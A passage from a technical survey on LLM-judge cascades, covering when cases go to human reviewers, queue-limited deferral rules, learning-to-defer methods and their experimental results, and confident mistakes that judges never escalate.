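A case goes to a person when the models leave it undecided, usually because the last model's confidence is below its threshold. This can also happen when several judges vote and disagree, and there is no further model to decide the case. Some cascades let an early stage send a case straight to a person, as early abstention does when the undecided cases go to reviewers.

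A model's answer can also indicate why it could not decide a case. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a content moderation system in which the model answers "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". Posts with unclear evidence, such as ambiguous video frames, go to senior reviewers. Posts that the guidelines don't cover lead to a change in the guidelines, which makes sense because a reviewer would have no rule to apply either.

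### What review adds

Reviewers change the result only on the cases they receive. If h is the share of all cases that people decide, a_h their accuracy on those cases, and a_m the accuracy the last model would have had on the same cases, then:

accuracy gained = h × (a_h − a_m)

In the 1,000-case example, 80 cases reached reviewers, and the fallback judge would have been right on 54 of them. Without reviewers, the cascade was right on 917 cases and cost 7,000 units. With them it costs 47,000 units, however well they do:

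| Reviewers right on | Their accuracy | Gain | Whole cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 of 80 | 90% | 8% × (90% − 67.5%) = +1.8 points | 93.5% |
| 54 of 80 | 67.5% | 0 | 91.7% |
| 48 of 80 | 60% | 8% × (60% − 67.5%) = −0.6 points | 91.1% |

In the middle row, the reviewers may overturn dozens of the fallback's verdicts, but they introduce as many errors as they correct. In the last row, the operator spends 40,000 units and ends up with six fewer correct verdicts. A better fallback also shrinks the gain. If the fallback would have been right on 66 of the 80, reviewers who are right on 72 add only six correct verdicts, at about 6,700 units each.

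People also tend to disagree on the cases that get escalated. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy* (2026) found that models were less certain on questions that divided human annotators, and *JudgeProfile* (2026) found that agreement among people was mostly between 0.40 and 0.71 on contested comparisons, compared with 1.0 on a control. If people would split two to one on all 80 cases and the majority view counts as correct, a single reviewer picked at random would be right on about 53, no better than the fallback. Three reviewers per case would do better but cost three times as much.

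Human review is worth its price if (a_h − a_m) × L is more than the reviewer's fee, where a_h − a_m is how much more accurate the reviewer is than the model and L is the loss from a wrong verdict. For moderation, Bachar and colleagues estimated the fee from review time and hourly pay, and the loss from customers who leave after undetected errors. The fee was about 64% of the loss, so review would have to raise accuracy by more than 64 percentage points to pay for itself. That is impossible on a yes-or-no question, because a model that gives the more likely answer is already right at least half the time, which leaves at most 50 points to gain.

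Their rule still escalates cases, partly because its cost formula counts errors twice. Suppose a missed error costs $1 and a review costs $0.64. The formula assigns a cost of $1 to a missed error and a gain of $0.36 to a caught one, a difference of $1.36. The true saving is only $0.36, because catching the error costs $0.64 instead of $1. With the double counting, review appears worthwhile once the chance of an error passes 32%. Elkan warned against this mistake of measuring costs from different baselines.

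### When reviewers cannot see every case

Cascades can leave many cases for people to review. The three-judge cascades in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* left about a fifth of cases undecided. For a developer who needs a million comparisons, that is about 200,000 cases. At one minute each, they would take one person about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work.

If reviewers can handle only R of N cases, the operator can sort the cases by the last model's confidence and send the R lowest. The threshold is then a quantile, the confidence of the R-th lowest case, instead of a fixed standard. Suppose reviewers can take 80 cases a week. In a normal week, 80 cases fall below 0.85, so the threshold is 0.85. In a harder week, 130 cases fall below 0.85, so reviewers take the lowest 80 and the threshold drops to, say, 0.76. The other 50 cases keep the fallback's verdicts.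 If the fallback is right on 40 of them and reviewers would have been right on 45, the shortage of reviewers results in five more wrong verdicts. In an easy week, only 50 cases fall below 0.85, and reviewers also check 30 verdicts that are probably right.

Review cost stays constant under this rule, but the error rate changes. An operator who tracks only the share of cases reviewed would see 8% every week, even when the workload has become harder. Recording the threshold as well would show that change.

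The least confident cases are not always the best ones to review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can fix the error, how much harm it does and how long the review takes. Suppose the fallback is 0.60 confident in its answer to a logic puzzle that reviewers nearly always solve, and 0.55 confident on a matter of taste where reviewers are right 60% of the time. Reviewing the puzzle improves expected accuracy far more. But in the paper's test, ranking by risk alone and by review value nearly tied on wrong-answer exposure when reviewers saw 20% of the outputs. Review-value ranking did better on another measure, but that result depends on the paper's assumptions about which types of error people can fix.

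An operator can also order cases for human review by the judge's verdicts, without a confidence score. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), a study of errors in two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas, sends reviewers the unreadable outputs first, then the cases marked uncertain, then the rejected ones, and the approved ones only if reviewers have time. In one of its two pipelines, accuracy was 28% on uncertain cases, 51% on rejected ones and 93% on approved ones.

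If the models pass on 100 cases a day and reviewers can handle 80, the operator has three choices:

- **Let the cases wait.** The backlog grows by 20 a day. After 20 working days, 400 cases are waiting and a new one takes five days to reach a reviewer. This works for a temporary surge but not for a permanent shortage.
- **Lower the standard.** The fallback's verdict becomes final on the 20 cases a day where it is most confident. Every case gets a prompt verdict, but more of the verdicts are wrong.
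- **Leave the cases undecided.** This is harmless when filtering training data. In a comparison of two chatbots, it removes mostly hard questions, so the result reflects how they handle easy ones.

Some cases stay undecided even after review. Li and colleagues' human adjudicator reached no decision on 11 of the 69 disputed JudgeBench pairs.

The choice between waiting and a lower standard can change from case to case. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer*, derive the best rule for a queue of limited length. A wrong answer, a review and each round that a case spends waiting all have a price. Let M be the cost of adding one more case to the queue, including the review fee and the extra waiting it causes. The system should send the case to an expert only if the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below

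1 − M / (cost of a wrong answer)

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 100, a review 20 and each round a case waits 1, and the experts finish a case every two rounds on average. If no more cases arrive, the judge should send a case to the experts when its confidence is below about 0.8 with an empty queue, or about 0.6 with ten cases waiting. With 15 waiting, the threshold falls below 0.5. A calibrated judge that chooses between two answers never has a confidence that low, so it would send nothing more until the queue shortened. If more cases are expected, the threshold is lower still, because each case added to the queue also delays later ones.

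Saketos and colleagues compared this rule with one that ignored the queue, using 50,000 medical exam questions. The two rules did equally well when experts finished each case before the next arrived. When experts were slower, the rule that ignored the queue did worse. The analysis assumes that experts are always right, so it doesn't cover situations where review makes results worse.

### A cascade of two models and an expert

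Fanconi and van der Schaar tested a complete chain of a small model, a large model and a human expert on multiple-choice questions. They simulated the expert by giving the cascade the dataset's correct answer whenever it sent a question to the expert.

The small model reasons step by step and gives an answer. A model then reads the question and the answer and predicts "yes" or "no" for whether the answer is correct. The probability of "yes" is the raw score. A Bayesian logistic regression, fitted to 100 labelled questions, converts this score into a probability that the answer is correct (the confidence) and a standard deviation for that probability (the uncertainty).

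The deferral policy accepts the small model's answer if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise has the large model answer from scratch. The abstention policy calls the expert if either model's uncertainty exceeds that model's threshold.

This differs from the usual rule for the last model in two ways. It ignores the large model's confidence, so the cascade would return an answer with a 30% chance of being right as long as that 30% was precisely estimated. The uncertainty also comes from the same raw score as the confidence, so it measures how precisely 100 examples determine the calibration curve at that score, not whether this particular question is unusual.

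Fanconi and van der Schaar first tested the deferral policy without the expert. They used four sets of questions and Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge cover school science, MedQA comes from US medical licensing exams, and MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams. To avoid depending on one threshold, the cascade escalated each question with a probability that depended on the small model's confidence.

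The measure was the accuracy gained per unit of extra cost, compared with using the large model on every question. A result of 0% means the cascade does no better than mixing the two models at random, and +100% means it gains twice as much accuracy for the same extra cost.

| Model that checks the small model's answer | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The small model itself | −4.4% | −5.2% | −13.6% | −4.8% |
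| The large model | +118.3% | +38.1% | +5.6% | −3.7% |

The standard errors are 9 to 17 points, so only the two science results with the large model as checker are clear gains. Another table in the paper lists the MedQA figure as −6.6%, which does not change the conclusion. Two pairs of Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

The gains probably would not carry over to judging. They depend on the large model using much less compute to check an answer than to write one, since it reads every question but reasons at length about only some. A judge's answer is often a single label, so checking the verdict would take the large model about as much compute as judging the case.

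The second experiment added the simulated expert and tuned the cascade's thresholds over 1,000 questions. The confidence threshold started at 0.5 and the two uncertainty thresholds at 0.05. Each question sent to the expert joined a training set with its correct answer, and an optimiser adjusted all three thresholds in batches of ten questions. The optimiser used the same three-part loss as early abstention, with a weight of 0.00001 on average cost and 0.1 on the share of questions sent to the expert.

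The optimiser needs a smooth function, so a steep S-shaped curve replaces each yes-or-no test against a threshold. On three of the four datasets, the cascade had a lower total loss than either model backed by an expert. On the fourth, MedQA, the difference was unclear.

The details of the formula weaken this result. With a weight of 0.1 and an expert who is never wrong, the cascade should send the expert any question the models have more than about a 10% chance of getting wrong. But the version of the formula the paper gives for the optimiser replaces the share of wrong answers with one minus the share of questions the models answer correctly. A question sent to the expert therefore counts as a failure and also incurs the 0.1 penalty, so it scores worse than a wrong answer. If the experiment used that version, the cascade had no reason to call the expert. The formula also estimates correctness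 from the models' confidence, so the expert's answers can affect the thresholds only if the operator refits the calibration.

If a system that learns from reviewed cases overestimates the model's accuracy on some kind of case, it stops sending those cases to experts and never gets the labels that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues address this by using the lowest estimate of the model's accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the reviews so far, so kinds of case with few reviews keep going to experts. In the worst case, the total extra cost of learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so the extra cost per case shrinks towards zero.

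### Pipelines in use

Few studies report measured results for all three stages on judging tasks. Li and colleagues list a final human review among the designs they did not test. The most complete figures come from a related task, sorting documents. *HIRA* (Tian, Chen and Queiroz, 2026) describes a system that sorts trade-finance documents into 80 categories, many of them near-synonyms.

The first stage uses a search engine instead of a judge to find similar documents that already have labels. It accepts their most common category if it has at least 67.5% of the weighted vote. Otherwise, a language model with 32 billion parameters reads the document and the similar ones. The cascade accepts the model's answer if its confidence is at least 0.95 and its category appears among the similar documents. The remaining documents go to a human reviewer.

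The system processed 30,233 documents, and one reviewer corrected the labels of 1,945 (6.4%) in about six working days. That is roughly 320 a day, or 90 seconds each in an eight-hour day. By the end of the run, the shares were:

| Stage | Documents received | Documents decided |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 100% | 61.6% |
| Language model | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Reviewer | 6.2% | 6.2% |

The reviewer's share had started at about 18.8%. It fell because every correction became a new labelled example for the search stage, with more weight if the search had got that document wrong. A correction also helps with later documents, a benefit that h × (a_h − a_m) leaves out. On 1,714 separate test documents, the system's accuracy rose from 88.0% with no corrections to 92.7% after 1,000. The next 945 corrections left accuracy unchanged but slightly improved the average score across categories, which counts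 rare categories as much as common ones. Tian and colleagues treat the corrections as true, so their figures don't measure how often the reviewer was wrong.

Reviewers' time, rather than computing power, was the main limit on the system, and the language model's threshold controlled how much of that time the system used. In tests on a public set of scanned documents, raising the search stage's threshold from 0.675 to 0.85 increased the share of documents that people corrected from 13% to only 14.3%, because the language model decided most of the extra documents itself. Raising the language model's threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 increased the share to 24.8%. The average score across categories rose from 0.907 to 0.942.

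That threshold did not work at first because small open models tended to output a confidence of exactly 0.950, the threshold value shown to them, for almost everything. Tian and colleagues replaced the number with a choice of five named levels, which spread the confidence ratings out again.

Moderation of live messages involves far larger volumes. DoorDash, a food delivery company, built a chat filter with three layers of models. A free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages, a fast and cheap language model checked the rest, and a more expensive one came last. Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, reports that the company's newer filter reviews more than 1,400 messages a minute and still needs human employees to oversee it. That rate is about two million messages a day, so if the first layer still clears 90%, about 200,000 a day go to the language models. Passing 1% of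 those to people would create 2,000 reviews a day, about six times what the trade-finance reviewer handled.

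## Training a classifier together with its rule for deferring to a human

Most cascades send a case to a human reviewer because the last model is unsure, whether or not the reviewer would do better. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, compares the model and the reviewer on each case. In its full form, an operator trains the classifier and its deferral rule together, so that the classifier can concentrate on the cases people judge badly.

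### From rejecting a case to choosing who decides it

Training a classifier together with its deferral rule grew out of learning with rejection, where a classifier may decline to answer for a fixed penalty, as in Chow's rule. In *Learning with Rejection* (2016), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri trained a classifier together with a separate rejector that picks the cases the classifier should not answer. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, c for a rejection and 0 for a right answer. With two possible labels, c must be below 0.5 for rejection to be worthwhile, because guessing at random has an average penalty of 0.5.

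A separate rejector helps when the classifier is too simple for its confidence to indicate reliably which cases to reject. Suppose a classifier sees one number between 0 and 10, answers "pass" above a cut-off, and is more confident the further the number is from the cut-off. Every case above 6 should pass, every case between 5 and 6 should fail, and the labels below 5 are random. The best cut-off is 6, and the system should reject everything below 5. A confidence threshold would instead keep the cases near 0, which are far from the cut-off, and reject the easy ones around 6. Cortes and colleagues use a similar one-dimensional example to show that no confidence threshold can produce the best rejection region.

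In learning with rejection, a classifier incurs a fixed penalty for each case it declines, regardless of who decides the case instead. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced this penalty with the next decision-maker's loss on the case and called the method learning to defer. They prove that it reduces to learning with rejection when the decision-maker has the same loss on every case. In their example, a model is bad at recognising melanomas that lack pigment. If the doctor is worse still at those, the model should answer even when its confidence is low.

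Madras and colleagues ran experiments on criminal records and health insurance records. They simulated the decision-makers with neural networks that received one piece of information the model didn't have. In one set-up, they flipped 30% of the simulated decision-maker's answers on one subgroup, such as younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The system that learned to defer sent fewer cases from that subgroup to the decision-maker. On the criminal records, it was more accurate at every deferral rate than a system trained with a fixed penalty for deferring, and its best versions were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone.

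### The best rule for one case

Let h(x) be the classifier's verdict on case x, m the human's verdict and y the right one. The rule r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it keeps the case. The cost c of asking the human is a fraction of the cost of a wrong verdict, so a $0.50 review and a $10 error give c = 0.05. The system loss is the average over all cases of

(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × ([m ≠ y] + c)

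where a square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A kept case costs 1 if the classifier is wrong. A deferred case costs c, plus 1 if the human is wrong.

The best rule follows from comparing the two options for a single case. Let p_c(x) be the classifier's chance of being right on x and p_h(x) the human's. Keeping the case costs 1 − p_c(x) on average, and deferring it costs 1 − p_h(x) + c. Deferring is therefore better when

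p_h(x) − c > p_c(x)

The threshold formula for a known error price has the same form but assumes that the second decider's accuracy is constant. Here that accuracy varies from case to case, so a single threshold on the classifier's confidence may not be enough.

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 chatbot replies, half in German and half in Finnish. It is right on 80% of the German replies and 70% of the Finnish ones, and its confidence is 0.80 on every German reply and 0.70 on every Finnish one. The only reviewer is fluent in German but reads Finnish poorly, and is right on 95% of the German replies and 60% of the Finnish ones. With c = 0.05, the rule defers the German replies, since 0.95 − 0.05 is more than 0.80, and keeps the Finnish ones, since 0.60 − 0.05 is less than 0.70.

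| Rule | German replies right | Finnish replies right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 80% | 70% | 75.0% |
| Defer if confidence is below 0.75 | 80% | 60% | 70.0% |
| Defer if confidence is below 0.85 | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Compare the classifier and the reviewer | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

With a threshold of 0.75, the operator pays for 500 reviews and gets 50 fewer correct verdicts than the classifier would have given alone. Better calibration would not help, because the confidence scores are already perfectly calibrated. The threshold does not account for how good the reviewer is at each kind of case.

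### Why train the two together

An operator could train the classifier in the usual way and add the comparison afterwards. Joint training can do better if the classifier is too small to handle every kind of case. Suppose the classifier in the example puts all its capacity into Finnish, reaching 78% accuracy there and dropping to 60% on German. Its overall accuracy falls from 75% to 69%, but the reviewer handles the German replies, so the system's accuracy rises from 82.5% to 86.5%.

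Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, tested joint training on artificial ten-dimensional data with two groups of cases. The classifier was linear, and the simulated expert was as accurate as possible on one of the groups. Over 200 random versions of the problem, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training a classifier on all the cases and then comparing confidences to decide when to defer. It also matched a system in which the group to leave to the expert was fixed in advance. The advantage appeared only when training ignored the classifier's errors on cases the expert got right, because otherwise the classifier was still fitted to both groups.

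Mozannar and Sontag expect the gains to be larger when data or model capacity is limited. A large model with plenty of data can learn both groups, so it benefits less from specialising. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) analyses the benefit theoretically.

Specialising can reduce accuracy when reviewers run short. In this example, if the operator made the model's verdict final on cases that don't fit in the queue, accuracy on German replies would be 60% instead of 80%. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, acknowledge that such a classifier may have a high error rate on the cases it defers. They offer an adjustable extra term in training that makes it learn those cases too, though it then specialises less.

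### One extra output for "defer"

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each of which has to change the loss slightly. The system loss counts errors, and a small adjustment usually leaves the count unchanged, so researchers instead minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferring as one more label. A classifier with K labels gets K + 1 outputs, and the usual softmax step turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. Let p_y be the number for the right label and p_defer the number for deferring. The loss on a training case is

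−log p_y − [m = y] × log p_defer

The first term raises the output for the right label, and the second raises the output for deferring, but only on cases the human got right. After training, the system defers if the "defer" output is at least as large as every label's output.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising this loss gives the best rule for c = 0. Researchers call such a surrogate consistent. At the minimum, each label's output is its true probability divided by 1 + p_h(x), and the "defer" output is p_h(x) / (1 + p_h(x)). All the outputs have the same denominator, so choosing the largest compares the human's chance of being right with the classifier's. If a reply has a 70% chance of deserving a pass and the reviewer has a 95% chance of judging it correctly, the outputs are 0.36 for pass, 0.15 for fail and 0.49 for defer, so the case goes to the reviewer. If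 the reviewer's chance is only 60%, the outputs are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the classifier keeps the case.

A weight α on the first term can reduce the influence of cases the human gets right. Values below 1 make the classifier specialise more, but the loss is consistent only at α = 1.

### What the experiments found

Mozannar and Sontag's main baseline trains one network to classify and another to predict whether the human will be right, then defers if the second network has higher confidence. It also uses the comparison rule, but its classifier cannot adapt to the human. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy joint training gained over this baseline.

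| Material | Human | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Simulated: perfect on some classes, guesses on the rest | 1.0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Simulated: 94% right on some classes, guesses on the rest | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Labels drawn from real annotators | 1.2 |
| Tweets, checked for hate speech | Simulated: less accurate on African-American English | 0.5 |

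The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 figures are averages over experts who know different numbers of classes. The gain was much larger with little training data. With only 2,000 training photographs and an expert who knew five classes, joint training reached 70.1% and the rival method 62.3%. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the larger gain to training one network instead of two.

The accuracy gain from joint training with real annotators is less impressive than it looks, because it came with many more human reviews. The jointly trained system classified 96.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 95.1% for the rival system and 95.2% for a typical annotator, so the rival did no better than asking an annotator every time. The jointly trained system sent 48% of the photographs to the annotator and the rival sent 21%, a difference of about 23 additional human verdicts for each error avoided. The experiment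 did not penalize deferring, so an operator who pays reviewers would need a comparison at equal numbers of reviews.

Mozannar and Sontag's experiments on chest X-rays do make that comparison, because they varied the share of images sent to a simulated radiologist. The radiologist was always right if the image showed a support device, such as a tube, and right 70% of the time otherwise. The experiments measured the system's AUROC, here its ability to separate images with a condition from images without it. Averaged over all shares, joint training led the rival by 0.007 to 0.027 on the five conditions, and led a plain threshold on the classifier's confidence by about twice as much. When the radiologist was equally accurate on every image, the rival and the plain threshold did equally well, because modelling the human helps only if the human is better at some kinds of case than at others.

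### Estimates above 100%

An operator may also want to know p_h, the probability that the human is right, for instance to weigh it against the reviewer's fee. Since the "defer" output at the minimum is p_h / (1 + p_h), the estimate of p_h is p_defer / (1 − p_defer). The softmax step allows p_defer to exceed 0.5, which makes the estimate greater than 1, an impossible value for a probability. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found such estimates for 39.4% of the test images in a CIFAR-10 simulation.

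They fix this by training K + 1 separate yes-or-no outputs, one for each label and one for "the human is right". Each output is converted into a probability separately, so the probability always lies between 0 and 1. In the same simulation, the average gap between the estimated and actual human accuracy fell from 7.6% (after capping the impossible estimates at 1) to 3.0%. The new loss is also consistent, and on hate speech, galaxy images and skin lesions the system was about as accurate as the best competing method or more accurate. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues later argued in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that softmax can still give calibrated estimates.

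### Underfitting when reviews are expensive

Narasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that the existing losses can leave the classifier poorly trained if deferring is expensive. Mozannar and Sontag's general formula, which allows for a fee for deferring, shows how this can happen. It weights each action by the highest cost of any action minus that action's own cost, and training pushes up the outputs in proportion to these weights. Suppose the fee is 0.2 and the human is wrong. Deferring then costs 1.2, a wrong label 1 and the right label 0. The weights are 0 for deferring, 1.2 for the right label and 0.2 for every wrong label, so training also pushes up the outputs for wrong labels.

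With 100 labels, the 99 wrong ones have a combined weight of 19.8 and the right one has a weight of 1.2, so the training target for the right label is only about 6%. That is still the largest target for any single label, but a small network may not learn such a slight difference. With two labels, as in most judging tasks, the target for the right label is 86%, so a pass-or-fail judge should be affected much less.

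Narasimhan and colleagues avoid the problem by first training the classifier in the ordinary way, then training a deferral function on top of it to predict when the classifier's chance of error exceeds the cost of the expert. This post-hoc approach also works with a model that the operator can't retrain, but the classifier no longer specialises in the cases it keeps.

### Hard to train exactly

Consistency guarantees the best rule only for a network flexible enough to represent any function. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues studied the case where both the classifier and the deferral rule must be linear. They proved that even when a perfect pair exists, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair noticeably better than guessing, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

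They offer two ways round this. One is an exact search for the pair with the fewest training errors, using software for integer programming. It becomes slow on large datasets. The other is a new surrogate loss:

−2 × log(p_y + [m = y] × p_defer)

Suppose the human is right on a case, p_y is 0.1 and p_defer is 0.9, so the system defers and gets the case right. The 2020 loss is still 2.4, because it also penalizes a low output for the right label, whereas the new loss is 0. On artificial data with 1,000 training cases, the exact search had an error rate of 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%, compared with a best possible rate of 7.5%. The 2023 paper left open whether any loss could have this advantage and also be consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) proposes losses designed to have both properties.

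Mozannar, Lang and colleagues also made the broadest comparison with a plain confidence threshold. The last column of the table averages results over nine tasks with real human labels. The tasks cover reoffending, photographs, hate speech and chest X-rays.

| Method | Artificial data with a perfect solution | CIFAR-10, simulated expert | Nine tasks with real human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the classifier's confidence | 88.2% | 74.7% | 86.6% |
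| Mozannar and Sontag's loss | 89.1% | 78.5% | 85.4% |
| Verma and Nalisnick's loss | 91.8% | 78.6% | 86.1% |
| New loss | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.5% |

Trained deferral clearly beats a plain confidence threshold when the expert is artificial and built to have sharp strengths and weaknesses. With real people, the plain threshold did as well as the best trained method and was ahead of it on five of the nine tasks. This is probably because these annotators were fairly good at everything, so low confidence from the classifier was already a good reason to ask them. Mozannar and colleagues recommend first trying a method that trains separate confidence estimates for the classifier and the human, but on these nine tasks it averaged 86.2%, slightly below the plain threshold.

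### Human verdicts on the training cases

Every method in that table except the plain threshold learns from both a right answer and a human verdict for each training case, and the two must come from different people. For X-rays, the right answer might be the consensus of three radiologists, and the human verdict could come from a fourth. At the earlier estimate of $0.20 a verdict for a rater's time, four people cost $0.80 a case, or $8,000 for 10,000 cases. An operator who only sets a threshold can have three people label 100 cases for $60.

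Researchers have found ways to train with fewer human verdicts. The surrogate losses require only a record of whether the human was right, so Mozannar and Sontag trained a model to predict this from 5,000 photographs with annotators' labels, then used it to fill in the missing entries for 50,000 others. This was the method that reached 96.3%. Charusaie and colleagues designed ways to choose the cases where a human verdict is most useful. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling verdicts from many people, on the grounds that people tend to make similar mistakes. Pooling also suits a review team with changing staff, but it loses information about individual strengths, such as a reviewer's fluency in German.

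### Several experts

According to Mao and colleagues (2024), most early work on learning to defer assumed one expert. With several experts, the network gets one "defer" output for each, and the system sends the case to the expert whose chance of being right, minus that expert's fee, is highest. The experts can include a fallback judge and a human reviewer.

Unlike a cascade, this system picks a decider once, as a router does, so it can go straight to the human and save the fallback's fee. But it must choose without seeing how confident the fallback would have been. In the museum example, the fallback's low confidence was the reason for asking a person.

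### When both deciders are fixed

Joint training requires access to the classifier's weights, so an operator who rents judges from a model provider can change only the rule for passing cases from one judge to the next. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) analyses this situation for a cascade of two fixed models. As with a human reviewer, the best rule is to escalate a case if the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of the call.

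A threshold on the first model's confidence can match this rule if it ranks the cases in the same order. Suppose the first model has a 60% chance of being right on case A and a 75% chance on case B, while the second model's chances are 62% and 95%. Escalating gains 2 percentage points on A and 20 on B, so B should be escalated first, but a confidence threshold would escalate A first because the first model is less confident there. If the second model were equally accurate on every case, the threshold would always rank the cases correctly.

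Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which a confidence threshold should fail, using image classifiers:

- **The second model is a specialist.** They trained it on every dog photograph in a large collection but on only 2% or 4% of the others. A confidence threshold sent it many photographs of other things, which it classified badly.
- **Some labels are random.** They replaced the training labels of up to 25 of the 100 classes with random ones. Neither model could learn those classes, so calls to the second model were wasted on them.
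- **The mix of cases changes.** They gave some classes a tenth as many training images as others, then tested on equal numbers. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, but the smaller one's confidence didn't show which cases those were.

The remedy is a small post-hoc network that reads the first model's probabilities for all the classes. In one version, it learns to predict +1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right and 0 otherwise, and the cascade escalates if the prediction is above a threshold. Deciding whether to escalate requires the second model's outputs only for the training cases. In all three situations, such rules were more accurate than a confidence threshold over much of the range of escalation rates.

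With an ordinary, well-trained second model, the learned rules offered little or no gain. One also overfitted badly when the specialist had seen 8% of the other photographs, which made the specialist's errors harder to predict. The post-hoc network had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units, so even a small network can need a nontrivial amount of data.

Judging resembles the specialist and random-label examples more often than an operator might hope. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on essay ratings, the expensive fallback was the weaker judge, so it could correct few of the decision model's errors. Where people's preferences split evenly, no judge can do much better than chance, so escalating those cases gains nothing.

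A post-hoc network may also have less information to use when the classifier is a judge. A classifier of 100 kinds of object outputs 100 probabilities, which can show, for example, that a photograph is probably of a dog. A judge choosing between two verdicts outputs only one independent number, because its two probabilities add up to 1. A rule that uses only this number can learn to give up on cases in a band of very low confidence, but it cannot distinguish a logic puzzle from a question of taste. To do that, it also needs the kind of task, the text itself or the judge's internal activations.

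### Deferral rules for language models

The simplest rule of this sort sets a separate threshold for each kind of task, and it has the best-documented gain on judging data. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the point rule violated the accuracy tolerance far less often with one threshold per benchmark than with a single threshold for all benchmarks.

Warren and Dras's classifier picks out the questions that the small model will get wrong and the large one will get right. It is a learned version of the comparison rule, but it defers to the large model instead of a person.

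Two papers from 2026 extend the approach to human review. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), on labelling data for online shops, criticises earlier routers for treating the stronger model as a reliable fallback. It includes human review among the router's possible actions, and each review both settles a doubtful case and supplies a label for later training. Saketos and colleagues keep the language model fixed and learn its accuracy at each confidence level while the system runs, so they don't need to collect a labelled dataset beforehand, as the post-hoc methods do. They contrast their method with a 2025 one by Lykouris and Weng, which trains the classifier itself during operation while deciding which cases to admit to review and when.

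Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, so the human's chance of being right is the same on every case. The comparison then reduces to a confidence threshold that changes with the length of the queue, so their method could not have learned to keep the Finnish replies.

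## Confident mistakes that are never passed on

Every rule for passing cases on depends on some sign of doubt, so a wrong verdict that the first judge gives with high confidence becomes final. In the 1,000-case example, the first judge kept 700 cases and got 35 of them wrong. A stricter threshold would catch only some of these mistakes, because they have different causes.

### Three kinds of kept mistake

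Some of these mistakes result from using the cascade, because the fallback would have corrected them. Others are shared errors, which the fallback would also make. Passing them on costs money without correcting them, so only a person or new evidence, such as a document to check the answer against, can catch them. The rest are apparent mistakes, where the verdict is reasonable and the label is wrong. They do no harm in themselves, but they inflate the measured error rate and can lead an operator to escalate more cases than necessary.

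In the example, the fallback is wrong on only 22 of the kept cases, so the two judges share at most 22 of the 35 mistakes. Counting the shared mistakes exactly requires both judges' verdicts on the same labelled cases.

These mistakes can be sorted roughly using data from Li and colleagues. The table covers the verdicts that Jev kept at a confidence threshold of 0.9. GPT-6's errors on the same items can be estimated from the difference in accuracy between the cascade and GPT-6 alone.

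| Benchmark | Kept by Jev | Jev wrong | GPT-6 wrong on the same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1,130 | 20 | 39 |
| JudgeBench | 123 | 7 | 4 |
| HaluEval | 2,491 | 171 | 165 |

On JudgeBench, GPT-6 would have corrected at least three of Jev's seven confident mistakes. On RewardBench, sending the kept pairs to GPT-6 would have nearly doubled the number of errors. Most of the confident mistakes are on HaluEval, where GPT-6 does barely better than Jev.

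Many of those are probably errors in the labels, not the judges' verdicts. In a subset of 240 HaluEval answers, a member of the research team checked every answer where either judge disagreed with the label, without seeing the labels or the verdicts. Both judges disagreed with the label on 26 answers, and the reviewer agreed with the judges on 24. Of these, 23 had been labeled hallucinated although the evidence supported them. With the labels corrected, Jev's errors on the subset fell from 30 to 10 and GPT-6's from 32 to 4. These counts include errors at any confidence, so they are only a rough guide to the 171.

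More expensive judges also make confident mistakes. When each judge saw each RewardBench pair once, 21% of Jev's errors, 41% of GPT-6's and 53% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's had a confidence of at least 0.9. On JudgeBench the shares were 12%, 25% and 68%. But Jev makes many more errors than GPT-6 on JudgeBench, so 6.5% of its confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 2.0% of GPT-6's.

### When the wrong answer is more elaborate

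The cascade's own loss grows when something misleads the first judge but not the fallback. Li and colleagues found such a case with 500 prompts from RM-Bench. Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting such as headings and lists. In a comparison, the two answers can have the same style, or either the right or the wrong one can have the more elaborate style.

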